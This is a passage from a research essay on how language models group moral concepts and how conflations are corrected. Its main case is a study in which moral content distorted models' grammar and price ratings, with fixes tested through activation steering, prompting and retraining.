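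None of these studies compares sibling categories with more distant ones while holding the task constant. A suitable experiment would be to fine-tune a model on bad answers about blackmail, then test it on kidnapping, theft and lying with prompts equally close to the training data. If its answers about kidnapping changed most, that would be good evidence that the model uses a category of coercion.

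### What a failed prediction shows

Suppose a recovered taxonomy puts blackmail under coercion, but training the model to refuse help with other kinds of coercion doesn't change its answers about blackmail. The taxonomy may be wrong, in which case a rival taxonomy should predict the model's behaviour better. For example, if the model classes blackmail as dishonesty, training it to refuse help with lies and forgery should change its answers about blackmail.

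The measurements may also be too noisy to reveal a real relationship. The correlation a researcher observes is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, even a perfect relationship between the things they measure would produce a correlation of only 0.55. Such noise is common in these studies. For example, the scores from the automatic judge that Li and colleagues used to rate harmfulness correlated with human scores at 0.60. Repeating both measurements with new prompts and a different labeller would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

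If the taxonomy is stable under repetition and predicts the model's other statements about categories, but not its actions, the likely problem is a gap between the model's statements and its behaviour. Changing the concept direction for coercion can test this. If the change alters the model's answers about what counts as coercion but not its refusals, the refusals don't depend on that direction.

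A prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to values, so researchers should count refusals, harmful actions and unfinished runs separately. In Jaipersaud and Creager's hardest mailbox, the model usually reached no decision, and a better taxonomy wouldn't have predicted that.

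## Correcting conflated or missing distinctions

A mismatch between a model's taxonomy and a human one isn't always the model's error. The right response depends on the kind of mismatch and on how firmly people agree on the alternative.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A model conflates two concepts when its judgments of one depend on the other, even though people judge them independently. For example, some models rate a well-formed sentence as less grammatical if it describes a crime. The model should change in this case, because grammar doesn't depend on the morality of what a sentence describes.

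A distinction is missing when a model treats two things that people keep apart as the same. In *CRADLE Bench*, some models called one child's harassment of another "child abuse", missing the distinction clinicians make between abuse by adults and abuse by children. A model used in a tool for clinicians should make that distinction too. It is less clear what should change when a model seems to lack the division between individualizing and binding moral foundations, because people in different societies don't consistently show it either.

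A model can also put a concept under the wrong parent. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes an image model that represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Biology can correct that error, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether training on people's data without consent is a privacy violation, as in the Reddit taxonomy, or belongs with the displacement of creative work, as in the MIT one. When human taxonomies differ, a developer can choose the parent that suits the purpose or give the concept both parents.

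Finally, a model may draw a distinction that people don't. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the two foundations involved in a dilemma only partly explained the dilemma's direction, and Moral Foundations Theory has no category for conflicts between foundations. If the unexplained part represents conflict, adding such a category to the human taxonomy might help, since a request that sets care against authority may need different handling from one that involves only care. If it comes from the narrative style of the test sentences instead, neither taxonomy needs to change.

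### Moral judgment in ratings of grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, detected one conflation and tried to correct it. They wrote 17 actions, ranging from planning an attack on a crowd to donating a kidney to a stranger, in four versions each, with more and more grammatical errors. This gave them 68 sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. They made a second set of 68 by keeping the actions and adding an irrelevant object at four prices. For example, the nurse who attends the kidney donor wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $39,500 Patek Philippe in another.

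People rated the first set of sentences for either morality or grammar, with about 41 raters per sentence, and the average moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.05. Nobody rated the value of the objects in the second set. The correlation of 0.05 for that set is between moral ratings and retail prices. It shows that the design is balanced, but not that people would ignore a crime when guessing the price of a nearby watch. The evidence that models differ from people is therefore stronger for grammar than for price.

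Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.46. It rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 out of 10, while people rated it 8.22. It rated the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29, though the sentence, as the paper quotes it, contains an error ("retirement saving") and people rated it 4.95.

The table shows how closely the ratings of some models followed morality and how closely they followed the property the model was supposed to rate:

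| Model | Grammar ratings: morality | Grammar ratings: human grammar ratings | Price ratings: morality | Price ratings: actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
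| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Eleven models, all with open weights, showed a significant grammar effect in the main analysis. The GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.6 models did not, nor did some open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5. Cho and colleagues write that closed-weight models don't show the effect, but GPT-3.5 does in their full table. The price effect was more common, appearing in 19 models, including GPT-5.4 nano, but not in the strongest models tested.

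Morality distorted the chat models' other ratings, but not the reverse. Every chat model's moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's, and at most 0.09 with grammar. A single correlation between two ratings can't show this asymmetry, so a study of conflation needs a standard of accuracy for each concept.

### Sentiment and other explanations

Immoral acts are also unpleasant to read about, so the models might have been responding to sentiment. Cho and colleagues tested this with morally neutral scenes, ranging from a hot bath on a cold day to a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. Pleasantness affected grammar ratings significantly in only one of the 11 models, and its average effect was less than half as strong as that of morality. All 11 correlations were positive, though, so sentiment may still contribute a little.

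Sentiment matters more for price. It had a significant effect in eight of the 19 models, and in GPT-5.4 nano the correlation for sentiment was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.46 for morality. That model may assign lower prices to objects near anything unpleasant, whether or not it is immoral. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral effects remained after adjusting for sentiment (0.30 for grammar and 0.46 for price), but Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the sentiment ratings.

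Unusual wording doesn't explain the grammar effect either. After Cho and colleagues adjusted for the probability Qwen2.5 7B assigned to each sentence, the correlation between the model's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49.

### Removing the moral direction

To find out whether moral information causes the errors, Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction by subtracting average activations for 48 harmful acts from those for 48 virtuous ones. They then changed each activation x at one layer to

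x′ = x − α(d·x)d,

where d is the moral direction with length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component of x along d. Setting it to 2 reverses that component, so an act that the model placed on the virtuous side moves an equal distance to the harmful side. Cho and colleagues used 2 because 1 didn't reliably change even the moral ratings. They don't know why, but suggest that the model may represent morality strongly or in several places.

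A simple calculation supports the idea of several places. Suppose a grammar rating is g + km, where g is the signal from grammar, m is the unrelated signal from morality, and k is the size of the leak. If the direction carries a share s of the leak, the intervention changes the rating to

g + (1 − αs)km.

If the direction carried all of the moral signal (s = 1), doubling the intervention would turn g + km into g − km, which is just as inaccurate. If it carried half (s = 1/2), the single intervention would remove half of the leak and the doubled one all of it. An improvement under doubling therefore suggests that the direction carries only part of the moral signal, at least if the model's ratings are roughly linear.

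In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also became more accurate, and two other models showed the same pattern. Ratings of animal sizes, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change. But the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68, so their shared variance fell from 85% to 46%.

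Cho and colleagues don't recommend the intervention as a repair, because suppressing moral information could do other damage. A developer could switch it on only for tasks such as pricing goods, where moral judgment isn't needed. That wouldn't help with a request that needs both pricing and moral judgment, such as advice on selling an inheritance fairly.

### Definitions, examples and step-by-step reasoning

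Changes to the prompt cost less and leave the model's activations alone. Cho and colleagues tried three with the affected models. Averaging their results gives:

| Prompt | Mean correlation of grammar with morality | Models still affected | Mean correlation of price with morality | Models still affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 11 of 11 | 0.54 | 19 of 19 |
| With definitions | 0.28 | 6 of 11 | 0.21 | 5 of 19 |
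| With rated examples | 0.53 | 10 of 11 | 0.51 | 16 of 19 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.10 | 0 of 11 | 0.18 | 4 of 19 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the grammar effect. The definitions worked better for price than for grammar, perhaps because the price definition included an instruction to ignore moral and emotional connotations, while the grammar definition referred only to plausibility.

The rated examples made the grammar effect stronger in 10 of the 11 models. The two grammatical examples described children playing happily and a girl finishing her homework. None of the four examples was a grammatical sentence about wrongdoing, so they didn't show the models that grammar and morality are separate.

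A lower correlation isn't always an improvement, because random ratings would also have a correlation near zero. OLMo's price effect fell from 0.89 to 0.01 with either definitions or examples, but the results for these prompts don't show whether its ratings became more accurate.

### Retraining on matched contrasts

Before retraining a model, it helps to know whether it lacks a distinction or has it but fails to use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. The grammar results point to a similar problem. Reversing the moral component made the model's ratings more accurate without adding any information about grammar, so the model must already have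 had the information it needed.

A training set meant to separate two concepts should include every combination of them. To separate threats from wrongs, it could use these four requests:

| | Wrong | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a threat | Threaten to publish a colleague's photographs | Announce a strike unless wages rise |
| Contains no threat | Forge a reference | Write an honest complaint |

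A model trained only on the photographs and the complaint could learn either to refuse threats or to refuse wrongs, because both rules fit those two examples. Training it on all four examples leaves only one rule that fits.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this repair on values, but a training experiment by Laubrock shows how it could go wrong. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages but made it rank human and AI texts in the wrong order on chat messages. The model had apparently learned a cue that has the opposite meaning in chats. A repair trained on workplace blackmail could similarly fail, or do harm, on threats between relatives.

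### Retraining on human similarity judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained image models on people's judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out. They first adjusted a teacher model to imitate these judgments. Its choices matched people's on 61.7% of new triples. Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is about 66.7%. They then used the teacher to label a much larger number of triples and trained other models to match those labels.

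For each triple, the teacher gives the probability that each pair is the most similar. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the other model's, training reduces

Σ p log(p/q),

with the sum running over the three pairs. Suppose someone applied the method to harms. For blackmail, kidnapping and fraud, the teacher gives 0.7 to blackmail–kidnapping, 0.2 to blackmail–fraud and 0.1 to kidnapping–fraud, while the model gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.37, and training lowers it by moving blackmail towards kidnapping. A second term keeps the model's weights close to their original values.

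On triples from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models did so 66% to 69% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. Retraining also moved lizards closer to other animals, and it improved results in 32 of 40 tests in which the models had to classify images after seeing one example per category.

Similarity judgments about moral concepts have no direction, so they can move blackmail closer to coercion but can't mark it as a kind of coercion. People may also disagree more about harms than about animals such as lizards, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that copying human judgment can reproduce its flaws.

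Making a model's distinctions more human-like may help it learn human values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave simulated learners fixed similarity judgments, some taken from language models, and rewarded them based on how people rated their actions. Learners with more human-like similarity judgments learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions.

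In a simplified case from their analysis, a learner that knows the scores y₀ and y₁ of two actions predicts the score of a third as

c(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + r),

where c is its similarity to each of the two and r is their similarity to each other. Suppose kidnapping and extortion both score −1 and r is 0.5. A learner that puts blackmail at a similarity of 0.6 to both predicts −0.8 for it, while one that puts it at 0.2 predicts only −0.27. The second learner is more likely to try blackmail before finding out how people judge it.

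The closest work on language models deals with ordinary words. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to movement. For English words, the correlation between the model's map and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, and not at all on five of the 11 dimensions. The maps come from ratings, so they don't show whether the model's activations changed in the same way. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggests using people's similarity judgments about triples of words to give language models a more human-like structure, which would be closer to what Muttenthaler and colleagues did.

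### Written principles

Developers can also train a model on written principles that define the categories, such as "a threat to reveal true information is coercion if the person making it has no right to what they demand". Unlike a similarity judgment, a written principle can specify which concept is broader, include exceptions and place one concept under two broader ones. People can also debate the principles before training begins.

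The definitions in Cho and colleagues' prompts suggest that principles can work, but only if they specify the confusion they are meant to prevent. A model might also learn to recite a principle without applying it, which would correct its stated taxonomy but not its output taxonomy.

### Rigidity under correction

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues argue that models show rigidity, meaning that they keep returning to certain positions despite explicit correction. Their main results come from asking models to predict the emoji in a tweet. DeepSeek-V3's consistency over five runs exceeded its accuracy by 0.53, and GPT-4o's by 0.39. The models were therefore often consistently wrong, but nobody tried to correct them, so these results don't show that they resist correction. Emoji choices also provide little evidence about values.

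Their alignment framework selects the least resource-intensive way to change how strongly a model expresses each of Schwartz's ten values. It goes through a prompt, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning, in that order, and selects new pretraining if none of these changes the value's expression enough. For the ten values in two small models (20 cases), it selected a prompt in 12 cases, reasoning in two, fine-tuning in five and pretraining in one (tradition in Qwen2.5 7B).

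On a second dataset, the framework's recommendation matched the least demanding method that worked in 14 of the 20 cases. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always recommending a prompt would have done better than the framework. Those 17 cases are also evidence against strong rigidity. A prompt raised even power in Qwen2.5 7B, which the framework's table assigns to fine-tuning, from 0.44 to the target of 0.85.

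These interventions change a model's priorities, which is different from changing how it groups values. Zhang and colleagues report that the other nine values changed little, and present this as precision. But in people, power conflicts with universalism, so raising one should lower the other. If an intervention can change one without the other, the model may not relate the two values as the Schwartz circle does.

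### A separate classifier

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply an explicit taxonomy in a separate classifier that checks requests or answers. The developer can then inspect the taxonomy, put blackmail under two parent categories, and revise a definition without retraining the main model or risking its other abilities.

If the classifier is a language model, it may conflate the same categories. Asking it about features instead of categories could reduce these errors. For example, it could answer separately whether a message contains a threat, whether the message makes a demand, and whether the sender has a right to what they demand. A fixed rule would then combine the answers. The strike letter and the threat to publish photographs would differ only on the last question. Step-by-step reasoning succeeded in Cho and colleagues' study, which is a modest reason to expect this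 approach to work.

A classifier can block an answer, but it doesn't improve the main model's judgment. If the model underprices a watch because a thief is wearing it, no harm category applies, so the classifier doesn't block the answer.

### Checks on a repair

A repair should work on concepts that were not in the repair's training data. If the training examples cover kidnapping and extortion, the test should include blackmail, in settings the examples didn't use. A useful check is to repeat the test without the items that most resemble the training data, as *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) does. The effect in Llama-3.1-8B was 23.3 points on all 60 items and 24.4 on the 39 that remained, so it didn't depend on near copies. The test also needs enough held-out concepts to estimate the success rate precisely, since success on eight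 harms out of ten gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 94%.

A repair should leave the model's other abilities intact, including those closest to what was repaired. Cho and colleagues' intervention passed the test on animal sizes but failed on moral judgment. Tests after retraining should also include unrelated topics to check for harmful answers, since narrow fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

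Researchers need to check a model's ratings against its behaviour. A model that now rates the strike letter as legitimate should also write it when asked, and a model that gives accurate prices in a survey should do the same when it helps a user sell a watch. Cho and colleagues leave tests of such behaviour to future work, so the practical effect of the conflation they found is unknown.

The last check is to recover the taxonomy again with a method the repair didn't use. A model trained on odd-one-out judgments will do well on more of them, so a better test would be to apply the subsumption rule to its free answers, with a labeller from another developer. If the model still groups blackmail with lying in those answers, the training has taught it to sort triples but left its taxonomy of harms much as it was.
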